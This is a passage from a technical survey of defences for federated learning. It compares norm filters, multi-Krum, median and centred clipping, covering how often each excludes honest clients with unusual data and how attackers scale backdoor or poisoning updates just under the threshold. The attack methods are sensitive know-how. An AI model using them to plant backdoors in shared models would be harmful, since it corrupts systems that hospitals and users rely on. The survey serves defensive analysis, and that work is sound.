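The most direct measurement of how often a norm filter rejects honest clients comes from Aljumaily and colleagues, who trained their intrusion detector without attackers at four values of κ. They ran each setting with ten sites for 30 rounds and repeated it with ten random seeds, which produced 3,000 honest updates per setting.

They also ranked the sites by how unusual their data was, measured by comparing each site's mix of traffic classes with the root dataset's. The measure is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that share no class. The table shows how often the filter accepted updates from the third of sites closest to the root dataset and from the third farthest from it. The last column gives the score when two sites sent reversed updates four times the normal length.

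| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Most typical third accepted | Least typical third accepted | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| κ = 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| κ = 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| κ = 5.0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 | 0.686 |

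At κ = 1.5, the least typical sites passed the test only a third of the time. If the least and most typical groups each contained three of the ten sites, the least typical group supplied about 18% of the accepted updates instead of 30%, and the most typical group supplied 44%. The gap between the groups shrank to about ten percentage points at κ = 2.5 and disappeared at κ = 3.5.

Rejecting 43.5% of honest updates lowered macro-F1 by a comparatively small 0.020 when there was no attack. Under attack, the strict filter did slightly worse than the loose one, so tightening the threshold did not improve protection in this test.

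Multi-Krum rejected 30% of updates because Aljumaily and colleagues set it to withstand three attackers, so it drops three of the ten updates in every round, even when no one is attacking. Its acceptances depended more strongly on how typical a site was than those of the strict norm filter (κ = 1.5). The rank correlation between a site's atypicality and the number of times the rule accepted it was −0.62 for multi-Krum and −0.52 for the norm filter.

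Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that multi-Krum systematically excludes the sites that hold rare attack classes, but the measure of atypicality does not quite establish this. Only 1,214 of their records are man-in-the-middle attacks. Even if one site with 20,000 records held every training example of that class, the class would make up less than 5% of its data and would barely change its ranking, which mostly reflects the common classes. Losing such a site would still hurt detection of the rare class, since recall on man-in-the-middle attacks was 0.73 for a site training alone and 1.00 with plain averaging.

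### Rejections the calibration missed

Every honest ratio in the calibration of κ was below 2.5, yet the filter rejected 9.2% of honest updates with κ set to 2.5. The shift affected more than a few extreme cases. The 90th percentile of the ratios was 1.60 in the calibration rounds and must have been close to 2.5 over the full runs.

The most likely explanation is that the ratios grew during training, as the quadratic model of local training predicts, although some of the other nine divisions of the data may also have been more uneven.

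The filter may also have raised some ratios by excluding sites from the model, as it did for the tenth client in the quadratic example. Round-by-round rejections for each κ would help separate these causes, but Aljumaily and colleagues did not report them. Whatever the cause, a multiplier that looks generous in the first few rounds can be too strict later, so a server should keep checking it.

### Separating the norm test from the direction test

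All four norm settings in the table also included a direction test, which rejected an update if the cosine of its angle to the reference was below −0.3, so the rejection rates combine two tests. At κ = 5.0, the norm bound is so loose that it should seldom reject an honest update, and the rejection rate was 0.8%. The direction test can therefore account for roughly 0.8 percentage points at most. The norm test must then have caused about 43 of the 43.5 percentage points at κ = 1.5, and more than eight of the 9.2 at κ = 2.5.

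The direction test rejected far more honest updates with a stricter threshold. With κ = 3.5 and a minimum cosine of 0, the system rejected 16.5% of honest updates over the run and 32% to 33% in rounds 20 to 30. With the looser minimum of −0.3, it rejected 2% to 5% in the same rounds. Macro-F1 again differed little, at 0.701 against 0.708.

Aljumaily and colleagues attribute the late rejections to honest updates gradually aligning with the reference. But closer alignment would reduce rejections, so the figures are more consistent with honest updates turning away from the reference as training converges.

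The direction test also explains why κ = 5.0 seems harmless in the table, where the score stayed at 0.696. Early in training, a typical reversed update is about 4.9 times as long as the reference, so it would pass a norm test at κ = 5.0, but the direction test caught such updates. A server that checks only norms could not loosen its threshold that far without letting this attack through.

### A norm filter and clients with high losses

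Some federations give more influence to the clients that the model serves worst. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q. Badly served clients then send updates with larger norms, which are the ones a norm filter removes.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured this conflict by testing H-nobs, a defence that removes a fixed number of the longest updates in each round and averages the rest. Each round had four attackers and ten honest clients, the latter drawn from 100 with moderately uneven data (α = 1). H-nobs removed the four longest updates, with q set to 1. The researchers counted how often it removed honest clients whose losses were in the highest fifth, over the first 300 rounds of runs with seven different attacks.

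H-nobs always removes four updates, so for every attacker it misses, it removes an honest client's update instead. This explains the values in the column for all honest clients.

| Task | Attackers removed | All honest clients removed | Highest-loss fifth removed | Highest-loss fifth removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 14.7% | 35.0% | 90.7% |
| MNIST | 61.1% | 15.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |
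| EMNIST, letters and digits | 66.1% | 13.5% | 24.0% | 70.2% |
| AG News, news topics | 68.6% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 80.0% |

H-nobs removed the clients with the highest losses 1.8 to 2.4 times as often as the average honest client. On every task, it removed no attackers under at least one attack, so it removed four of the ten honest clients instead.

In such a case, the filter can be worse than no defence. In the sign-flip attack, each attacker sent the negative of the honest average. An average usually has a smaller norm than the updates in it, so H-nobs probably kept all four attackers. If the ten honest updates were identical, plain averaging would move the model by (10 − 4)/14, or 43%, of an honest update. Removing four honest clients would reduce this to (6 − 4)/10, or 20%. The real loss is greater because H-nobs removes the updates with the largest norms. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under this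 attack was 76.5% without the filter and 12.2% with it, counting only the three of five filtered runs that finished.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary norm filter would produce. The fairness weights deliberately lengthen some updates. At round 600 of a run on MNIST, a client at the 90th percentile of loss had about 1.5 times the loss of one at the 10th percentile, and the weighting alone made its update 1.5 times as long. H-nobs also always removes four updates per round, whereas a filter with a threshold can accept them all.

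A server with some trusted data can filter on more than the norm. Sun, Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses 20 trusted examples per class to work out what an update from each class looks like. It rejects updates that are too large or that no mixture of classes could have produced. The method removed 86% to 99.8% of attackers. It also removed at most 9.7% of the highest-loss honest clients, except under one attack on AG News, which made it reject 68% of them.

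### Evidence from rules that measure distance

Much of the other evidence on excluded honest clients comes from rules such as Krum, the median and centred clipping. These rules measure an update's distance from the other updates or from a consensus rather than its norm, so they can exclude an update of ordinary length that a norm filter would accept. The results below therefore show what happens when a server excludes or discounts honest clients, but not how often a norm filter would do so.

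#### Rare aeroplanes, 2020

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Attack of the Tails*, a study of backdoors hidden in rare inputs. They collected pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, and divided them between one attacker and ten honest clients out of 200. Ten clients took part in each round.

Krum never chose an update from any client that held the Southwest pictures, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several honest clients with these pictures were in the same round. If the server samples clients at random, an honest client with these pictures is joined by another in only about 35% of its rounds.

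In a second experiment, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues spread CIFAR-10 evenly over 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes. An attacker took part for 50 consecutive rounds. With Krum, the backdoor failed, but the shared model did poorly on the WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned from the honest client's pictures but also learned the backdoor.

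The AP ratio summarises the harm by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest. It is 1 when the model is equally accurate for every client and 0 when it gets everything wrong for one of them. The ratio was lower with Krum than without it.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Krum keeps only one update per round, so even random selection would miss any given client in all 50 rounds about 57% of the time. The extra pictures also roughly doubled the honest client's dataset. With the same number of epochs, it would have taken about twice as many training steps as the others, which may be part of why its update stood out.

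In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) calls the accuracy that such rules lose on uneven data the robustness tax. His alternative scores each update by its squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and changes weights only when an update is a clear outlier. This protects honest clients whose updates vary by ordinary amounts, but not necessarily a single honest client with an unusual update. If the other clients are all about equally far from the median, his default settings start to reduce a client's weight once it is 1.6 times as far away. At twice their distance, it keeps only about 0.25% of its weight.

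#### Hospitals with distant updates

Malkani tested such rules on data already divided among medical centres: the heart-disease records from four hospitals, survival data on breast-cancer patients from six regions, and skin images from six centres. No hospital was malicious in the runs below, but each rule was set to withstand one attacker.

Influence is a hospital's actual share of the combined update divided by the share it would have under plain averaging, so 1 means no change. The score is accuracy for heart disease, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) for skin images, and the C-index (the percentage of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly) for breast cancer. All hospitals had equal weights.

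| Dataset and rule | Overall score | Worst-served hospital | Least influential hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, plain averaging | 70.9 | 66.6 | – |
| Heart, median | 72.8 | 69.8 | Switzerland, 0.49 |
| Heart, centred clipping | 73.4 | 70.7 | Switzerland, 0.64 |
| Breast cancer, plain averaging | 82.0 | 64.3 | – |
| Breast cancer, median | 79.2 | 65.6 | South, 0.64 |
| Breast cancer, multi-Krum | 81.2 | 63.8 | West, 0.58 |
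| Breast cancer, centred clipping | 81.9 | 64.3 | West, 0.87 |
| Skin, plain averaging | 49.6 | 43.8 | – |
| Skin, median | 44.3 | 37.1 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Skin, multi-Krum | 48.0 | 36.8 | Centre 3, 0.00 |
| Skin, centred clipping | 49.4 | 43.5 | Centre 0, 0.83 |

A hospital's distance from the consensus predicts its loss of influence better than its size does. For the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping, the rank correlation between distance and influence was between −0.49 and −1.00 on all three datasets, though the heart data has only four hospitals to rank. Size does not predict who loses influence, since those who did include the smallest heart hospital (Switzerland), the largest skin centre (centre 0), and the second- and third-largest breast-cancer regions (West and South).

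Reducing a client's influence did not always make the model worse. On the heart data, the median halved Switzerland's influence but raised both the overall score and the score of the worst-served hospital. On the skin images, the median cut the overall score by 5.3 points and the worst centre's by 6.7. Krum did the most damage, lowering the overall score on the breast-cancer data by 13 points. It gave Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients, 4.4 times its normal influence, which means it chose Canada in about 73% of rounds.

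#### Why centred clipping cost so little

Centred clipping keeps every update in the average but moves any update farther than a set radius from a central estimate closer to it. Without an attack, the overall score was within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the breast-cancer and skin data and 2.5 points higher on the heart data. Even the least influential hospital kept at least 83% of its share on the first two datasets and 64% on the heart data.

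The method also limited the damage from attacks. When the largest hospital attacked, the attack itself lowered performance by 1.2 points on the heart data, 2.9 on the skin images and 8.7 on the breast-cancer data, compared with 7.2, 8.5 and 18.8 points under plain averaging.

Centred clipping scores almost as high as a plain average that gives hospitals equal weight. On the skin images, however, weighting the plain average by dataset size raises its score to 54.8, 5.4 points above unweighted clipping. Clipping with size weights reaches 54.6 but loses 16.1 points when centre 0 attacks. Malkani recommends either unweighted centred clipping or a rule that selects updates by count and applies the weights afterwards.

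### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Average accuracy can stay high when a filter rejects honest clients, because the remaining clients often hold similar data. One client's gain can also offset another's loss in the average. On the skin images, the geometric median raised accuracy at the smallest centre from 76.6% to 91.3%, while the overall score fell from 49.6 to 44.2.

A large loss on one class can also produce a small change in macro-F1. If F1 fell by 0.30 on one of the 15 classes in the intrusion-detection task and stayed the same on the other 14, macro-F1 would fall by 0.020, the difference between κ = 1.5 and κ = 3.5. Aljumaily and colleagues did not report results by class for κ = 1.5, so it is unclear whether the loss was concentrated in one class.

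Sun, Liu and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST when they set their own filter to handle four attackers and reduced the actual number from four to zero. Accuracy stayed stable, but the filter rejected honest clients in place of the missing attackers. In the worst case, the share of the honest clients' fairness weight that it kept fell from 84% to 61%.

#### Rejection rates by group

Splitting the honest rejection rate by group shows whose data the filter discards, as well as how much. At κ = 2.5, for instance, the filter rejected 9.2% of honest updates overall, but 14.0% of those from the least typical sites and 4.2% of those from the most typical. Aljumaily and colleagues grouped sites by class mix, and Sun, Liu and colleagues grouped clients by loss.

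Outside an experiment, the server's operator does not know which rejected clients are honest. In a small, fixed group, such as a group of hospitals, the operator can at least count each member's rejections over time and ask about any hospital that the filter keeps excluding.

#### Accuracy for each client

A model can still perform well for a rejected client if other clients hold similar data, so the model's accuracy on that client's data is a better measure of harm than rejection. Malkani reported results for the worst-served hospital, and Sun, Liu and colleagues reported the average accuracy for the worst-served 10% of clients.

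These measures can reveal damage that doesn't show up in the average. On the heart data, one attack that hid malicious values within the spread of the honest ones was the mildest on average, but with median aggregation it still cut the worst honest hospital's accuracy by 9.5 points.

Results for a single client can be very noisy, however. Switzerland has 16 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by about six percentage points. For this reason, Malkani excluded breast-cancer regions with fewer than three deaths in the test data from the comparison of worst-served regions. The AP ratio has the same weakness because it depends only on the best and worst clients.

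#### Leave-one-out controls

Malkani also retrained the model without each hospital in turn. The excluded hospital still drew its random batches, so the others trained on the same batches in the same order as before. The difference between each run and the full one measures the value of the excluded hospital's data.

For plain averaging, the control shows the effect of a filter that rejects one honest hospital in every round and weights the others equally. On the heart data, the overall score fell by 8.2 points without Cleveland and by 12.8 without Hungary. It fell by 3.8 points on the breast-cancer data without the largest region, and by 10.6 on the skin data without the largest centre.

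The excluded hospital can lose much more on its own patients. Hungary lost 34.4 points by leaving the federation, the European breast-cancer region lost 14.9 and one of the skin centres lost 42.0. These are the largest losses under any of the rules, so they don't represent a typical hospital.

The same control can show that a hospital's updates had no effect even though the rule never rejected them. With the size-weighted median on the skin images, centre 0 determined the result because it held more than half of the weight. The other five centres lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving, so taking part had barely helped them.

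Leave-one-out runs also separate the damage an attacker does from the loss of its honest data. When Cleveland attacked and the server used the median, the overall score fell by about 19 points. It fell by 19.1 points in the control run without Cleveland, so almost all of the loss came from the missing data, and the defence had worked.

The drawback is the amount of training. Each hospital needs its own extra run, and Malkani repeated the runs with 20 random seeds. His study took 54,214 training runs, which was feasible because he used small linear models. A federation that trains a large network or includes thousands of phones could run such controls only for a few selected clients or groups.

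## Attacks that stay within the accepted size

A norm filter rejects some honest clients, yet it accepts any malicious update that is short enough. The test ‖u_i‖ ≤ B limits an update's length but not its direction. An attacker who knows B can therefore send an update just inside the threshold in every round, in whichever direction does the most harm.

Attackers can often learn the threshold B or come close to it. In the system of Aljumaily and colleagues, the servers publish it every round. An attacker can also estimate the rough size of an honest update by training normally on its own data. Staying within the threshold slows the attack, but this offers little protection if the attacker can take part in many rounds or needs only a small change to the model.

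### Backdoors under a norm limit

Sun and colleagues (2019) tested a backdoor attack on digit recognition in which the attacker knew the norm threshold and was one of 30 clients in every round, so it sent 3.3% of the updates. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor, but thresholds of 5 and 10 did not. With the threshold at 10, they also varied the number of writers whose 7s the attacker wanted the model to misread, from 10 to 50, and the backdoor grew weaker as that number rose. Each writer's 7s look different, so adding target writers gives the model more to learn and gives honest clients more examples that counteract the backdoor.

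They did not think their attack was the strongest possible. They suggested that an attacker might search directly for the most harmful update of the permitted length, or plan its updates over several rounds.

A year later, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues showed that the choice of target matters as much. In an edge-case backdoor, the attacker picks inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that almost never occur in the training data. In one example, the attacker labelled the Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, the attacker labelled 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s.

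They tested the attack against defences on two tasks, classifying photographs with 200 clients and classifying the sentiment of tweets with 1,948. Ten clients took part in each round, and one of them was an attacker in every tenth round, so the attacker sent 1% of all updates. When the attacker kept its model within a carefully chosen distance of the shared one, the backdoor got past norm clipping, Krum, multi-Krum, a geometric median and a small amount of added noise. An attacker who only changed its training data and otherwise trained as instructed also got past norm clipping. They suspect that it planted the backdoor a little at a time. Less frequent attacks took longer to work, but even very rare ones succeeded if training went on long enough.

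Their theory helps explain why rare inputs need only a short update. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Suppose alterations of size ε are enough to fool a network on m inputs of the attacker's choice. Then, under certain conditions, the attacker can plant a backdoor for those inputs by changing the weights of a single layer, and the change need be no larger than

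ε·√m/ρ

The smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations, ρ, measures how distinct the training inputs and the attacker's inputs are at that layer. The theorem also gives a minimum size for the change, and this minimum grows as the attacker's inputs become more like ordinary ones. Unusual inputs are therefore easier targets, because the attacker can change the answer for them without disturbing much else.

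Honest clients can protect a model by holding correctly labelled examples of the inputs an attacker targets. In the experiments, the backdoor weakened as their share of these examples rose, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. Adding noise is a less attractive remedy, because enough noise to suppress the backdoor reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on ordinary images, again harming clients with rare data most. Noise can even help attackers. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attackers disguised malicious updates as ones carrying differential privacy noise, and their backdoors succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences.

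### One attacker among twenty

In September 2025, *Hammer and Anvil* found no usable threshold that defends against even one attacker. Sun and colleagues' earlier result with a threshold of 3 had left open the possibility that a well-chosen threshold would be enough.

In the experiment, 20 clients trained an image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The attackers knew the server's rule, its settings and every honest update before sending their own. To get past a norm bound, an attacker needs to know only the threshold, so that it can scale its update to exactly that length. The paper reports how many attackers were needed to break each defence, with and without a repair step in which the server retrains the combined model on 2,000 clean images, fewer than an average client holds.

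| Defence | Fewest attackers that broke it | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Fewest attackers with the repair step added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% | 1 |
| Norm bound | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% | More than 8 |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 2 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | More than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% | More than 8 |

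Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the group averages. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them to the median norm and adds noise. Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that are least unusual by three distance measures.

The model with the norm bound was more accurate than the undefended one, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The repair step helped, but four attackers at the threshold could still push the model too far for the repair to undo the backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* explains that a limit on outliers stops large deviations from the honest average and retraining on clean data removes small ones, so an attacker succeeds if some deviation in between escapes both. No such deviation was found for Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics with up to eight attackers, although accuracy was then only 75% to 80%.

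This is strong evidence against using a norm bound alone, because these clients had evenly divided data, which tends to make honest updates similar in length and lets a server set its threshold close to them. But the tabulated results cover only one threshold and one image task. The conflict with Sun and colleagues' result probably comes from differences in the setting. Their honest clients held correct examples of the targeted digits and their network was much smaller, while in *Hammer and Anvil* the honest clients held no images with the attacker's trigger. One attacker in 20 can also move the model further than one in 30 at the same threshold.

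### Adding a test of direction

A server can also test an update's direction. Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much this adds to the norm test by giving their attackers the threshold and the reference update. The norm test alone had worked well against their simpler attack, which sent oversized reversed updates. The better-informed attackers also sent updates that opposed honest training, but scaled them down to 0.95B. When the server also tested direction, they turned the updates just far enough to pass. The table shows the average macro-F1 over ten runs. Without an attack, it was 0.69 to 0.71 for all of these rules.

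| Rule | Two attackers of ten | Three attackers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Norm test alone | 0.398 | 0.039 |
| Norm test, and cosine with the reference at least −0.3 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| Norm test, and cosine with the reference at least 0 | 0.677 | 0.640 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.683 | 0.693 |

Against these attackers, the norm test did no better than plain averaging because it accepts updates much longer than a typical honest one. With κ = 3.5, an update of length 0.95B is 3.3 times the reference length, while the median honest update early in training was 1.22 times the reference length. Two attackers' updates can therefore add up to 6.7 reference lengths, against at most 9.8 from eight typical honest sites. Three attackers' updates can add up to 10, against at most 8.5 from seven typical honest sites, so the model moves backwards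 even if all the honest sites agree.

A minimum cosine of −0.3 admits updates up to about 107° away from the reference, and the attackers chose a cosine of −0.28. Most of each attacker's update was therefore perpendicular to the reference, and only about 0.9 reference lengths pointed backwards. Together, three attackers pushed back with 2.8 reference lengths instead of 10. The servers never rejected these attackers, so the gain came entirely from limiting how far accepted updates could push backwards. The stricter minimum of 0 left them no backward push, but it also made the server reject 16.5% of honest updates when nobody was attacking.

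Multi-Krum did best with three attackers, but the comparison favours it because the attackers had shaped their updates to pass the norm and direction tests and had not adapted them to multi-Krum.

Neither the norm test alone nor both tests together stopped the unscaled backdoor that had defeated plain averaging; its success rate was still 1.000. The malicious sites' updates were short and pointed in nearly the same direction as the reference, because most of what the sites learned was ordinary traffic classification. Trimmed mean, which discards extreme values one parameter at a time, cut the success rate to 0.054. The trigger used three little-used features, so the attackers' values for the parameters tied to those features were probably extreme. Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor in five of the ten runs and let it through completely in the other five.

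Even when the sites tripled the length of their backdoor updates, the attack's success rate was 0.901 with the norm test and 0.872 with both tests. Clipping handles such mild scaling much better.

### How many attackers to expect

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that experiments with 20% or more of clients malicious are a poor guide to services used by millions of people. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. They put the price of a phone at about $25. The attacker must also break into each device, avoid malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with the app. They estimate that an attacker who can alter updates could control at most 0.01% of clients, and one who can only feed in bad data at most 0.1%. Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones, which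 would cost $2.5 million at that price.

The study simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 or 50 in each round, and attacked them with updates meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. The attacker knew the norm threshold and scaled its updates to match. With up to 1% of clients malicious, norm clipping lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on all three datasets, about as little as multi-Krum and trimmed mean, and it takes far less computation. The study concludes that a large service needs nothing more elaborate against this kind of attack.

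The result is plausible because each client's influence is limited. If attackers send a share a of all updates and every update passes the test, they can move the model by at most a·B per round on average. At that maximum rate, with B = 3, reaching a target at distance 2 takes four rounds when a = 20%, 67 rounds when a = 1% and about 6,700 rounds when a = 0.01%, even if honest clients never undo the movement.

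This average does not depend on the number of clients per round, because a larger round includes attackers more often but gives each of them proportionally less weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect except on plain averaging. Plain averaging has no threshold, so a single attacker can ruin the model, and the outcome depends on the chance of drawing one.

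The effects of slow attacks still accumulate over many rounds. In a 5,000-round run with 0.1% of clients malicious, norm clipping was the only one of the three defences that lost accuracy, though the loss was below 5%.

The published tests differ in what they assume, and these differences account for most of the disagreement.

| Test | Attackers' aim | Attackers' share of updates | Clients per round | Attacker's knowledge | Result with a norm limit |
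|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Backdoor for certain writers' digits | 3.3% | 30 | Threshold | Stopped at B = 3, not at 5 or 10 |
| Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues | Backdoor for rare inputs | 1% | 10 | Threshold | Backdoor planted |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lower accuracy overall | Up to 1% | 25 or 50 | Threshold | Loss below one point |
| *Hammer and Anvil* | Backdoor with a trigger | 5% | 20 | Threshold and all honest updates | Success rate of 90.5% |
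| Aljumaily and colleagues | Lower accuracy overall | 20% or 30% | 10 | Threshold and reference | Macro-F1 of 0.398 or 0.039 |

The case for simple norm limits is convincing for attacks on overall accuracy in very large federations, but it does not extend to backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out of their experiments. They acknowledge that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite strong defences, and edge-case backdoors needed only 0.5% to 1% of clients. That is at least 50 times the 0.01% they consider realistic for attackers who alter updates, and none of these studies tested edge-case backdoors at that lower share.

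Small federations need a different argument, because one malicious site among ten is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software, so an attacker is unlikely to gain lasting control of one. They tested only data poisoning in this setting, with 50 organisations, and found that it had no effect even on plain averaging. However, contracts do not prevent malfunctions, and a malfunction can spoil a hospital's updates for many rounds.

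Much of the field still uses the higher numbers. In their 2025 review of defences, Khan and colleagues, including Shejwalkar, call 20% a common benchmark and use it in their experiments so the results can be compared with earlier work.

### Why a lower threshold is not the answer

A server might lower the threshold to weaken attacks that stay under it, but lowering it too far would exclude honest updates. If the threshold is s times the length of a typical honest update, an attacker at the threshold has s times the influence of a typical honest client.

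The table shows the share of clients that must be attackers to fully cancel the honest clients' combined step and stall training, assuming the server accepts every client's update. The columns differ in how well the honest clients' updates agree, because disagreement makes their average shorter than the individual updates.

| s | Honest updates all point the same way | Honest average is half as long as a typical update | Honest average is a tenth as long |
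|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 2.9 | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| 5 | 17% | 9% | 2% |

The intrusion detector's threshold was 2.9 times the median honest update, which puts its breaking point at 26% if the honest sites agree. The tests used attacker shares of 20% and 30%, and the damage was already severe at 20%, as expected from the table if the sites agreed only in part.

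Unusual data makes this worse because it spreads out the lengths of honest updates, so the server needs a larger s to keep everyone, and because it makes the updates point in more varied directions, which shortens their average. Lowering κ from 3.5 to 1.5 would reduce the largest combined push of three attackers from 10.5 reference lengths to 4.5. But at κ = 1.5, the server rejected 43.5% of honest updates in the runs without attackers. At that rate, about four of the seven honest sites would remain, with a combined push of at most 6 reference lengths.

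### A limit for every aggregation rule

Some of this difficulty lies in the data, and no rule can remove it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how many attackers any method can tolerate when honest clients disagree. They measure disagreement with a condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Their B clashes with the norm threshold B, so the letter D replaces it here. Let g_i be the gradient of honest client i's loss at the current model, and g the average of these gradients. The condition is that, at every model,

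average of ‖g_i − g‖² over the honest clients ≤ G² + D²·‖g‖²

G limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, which is where training on the honest data would stop, and D limits how much that disagreement can grow as the average gradient gets longer.

In the quadratic model's example of ten clients in one dimension, nine have their best model at 0 and one has it at 10. Their gradients differ by the same amount wherever the model is, and the average squared difference from the mean is 9, so G = 3 and D = 0. D is above zero when the clients' losses curve by different amounts. For example, if one client's gradient is w and another's is always 0, the average is w/2 and each client is w/2 away from it. That distance grows in proportion to the average gradient, so G = 0 and D = 1. Allouah and colleagues use this pair of clients to show that a fixed limit G² fails even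 in simple regression.

They proved that no method can guarantee a good model unless the share of attackers satisfies

f/n < 1/(2 + D²)

With D = 0, this is the familiar requirement of an honest majority. With D = 1 the limit is a third, and with D = 2 it is a sixth. Below the limit, some error still remains. If μ is the least curvature of the honest clients' average loss, the loss that any method can guarantee is above the best possible value by at least

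(G²/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + D²)·f)

The table gives the last factor for 100 clients.

| Attackers | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No guarantee |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3.00 | No guarantee |

This error comes from the server's uncertainty about which clients are honest, so more training does not reduce it. If G = 0, the same model is best for every honest client, and the bound falls to zero.

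The experiments fit the theory reasonably well. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single class, and added one to nine attackers who reversed their gradients. They tested trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, in each case first averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients. That limit corresponds to D of about 1.4. The clients sent single gradients, so the result does not apply exactly to updates from many local steps.

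The convergence proof requires the squared distance between the server's result and the honest average to be at most a constant times the spread of the honest updates. The best rules meet this condition, but a norm filter does not. If all honest updates are identical, the spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that update, but a norm filter also averages in any malicious update of acceptable length. The guarantee therefore does not cover a norm filter for any choice of constant, even when all clients have the same data.

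### Two updates of equal length

The proof of the limit uses a case in which the server cannot tell honest clients from attackers. Suppose f clients have data that favour a model z, and another f clients have data that favour the model 0. The remaining clients also favour 0, but so weakly that their loss hardly changes between the two models. The clients favouring z could be honest clients with unusual data, while the f clients that strongly favour 0 are attackers, or the clients favouring z could be the attackers. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any model it chooses is wrong by a wide margin in at least one of them.

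This problem is clearest for a norm rule when the current model lies halfway between 0 and z. The two opposing groups then send updates of equal length in opposite directions, so any rule based only on length must accept both groups or reject both. If it accepts them, their updates cancel and the model stays near the midpoint. If it rejects them, the remaining clients slowly draw the model to 0. That is the right result if the clients favouring z were attackers, but if they were honest, the server has excluded the data that the model lacked.

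In the Southwest example, an honest client labels its photographs of the planes as aeroplanes, while an attacker labels similar photographs as trucks. Both may well send updates of the same length. The updates differ in direction, but the server can tell which one is right only if it has correctly labelled pictures of such planes. A small root dataset is unlikely to contain any, because the photographs are rare, which is also why they are valuable to the model.

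## Clipping and rescaling instead of rejection

A norm filter accepts or rejects each update whole. With norm clipping, the server instead shortens a long update and keeps it in the average:

clip(u_i) = min(1, B/‖u_i‖)·u_i

Clipping leaves an update unchanged if its length is at most B, and otherwise shrinks it to length B without changing its direction. With B = 3, the update (4.8, 3.6), which has length 6, becomes (2.4, 1.8).

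Sun and colleagues' argument that clipping and rejection are equivalent applies only to attackers who know the threshold B and keep their updates under it. An honest client doesn't adjust its update to stay under B, so rejection can discard an update that clipping would only scale down.

### One long update under four rules

Suppose four clients with equal weights send updates of length 1, 1, 1 and 6, the reference norm is 1, and B = 3. A client's share of influence is the length of its update after the rule is applied, divided by the sum of all four lengths. The last column assumes that the first three updates point right and the fourth points up, and gives the resulting change to the model in those two directions.

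| Rule | Share of each of the first three | Share of the fourth | Change to the model (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11% | 67% | (0.75, 1.50) |
| Rejection above 3 | 33% | 0% | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Clipping to 3 | 17% | 50% | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Rescaling every update to 1 | 25% | 25% | (0.75, 0.25) |

If the fourth client is honest and the only one with a certain kind of data, rejecting its update removes the "up" direction from the model entirely. Clipping leaves half of it, and rescaling leaves a sixth.

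If the fourth client is an attacker who knows B, as Sun and colleagues assumed, it sends an update of length 3 and moves the model by 0.75 under either rejection or clipping. Rejection is better against a cruder attacker or a broken device. If either sends an update of length 6, rejection discards it, whereas clipping still lets it move the model by 0.75.

When some honest updates exceed the norm bound B, clipping also limits attackers more tightly than rejection does. Clipping keeps all n clients, so f attackers can shift the average update by at most f·B/n. Under rejection, this limit rises with each honest client the filter drops, because fewer clients remain in the average.

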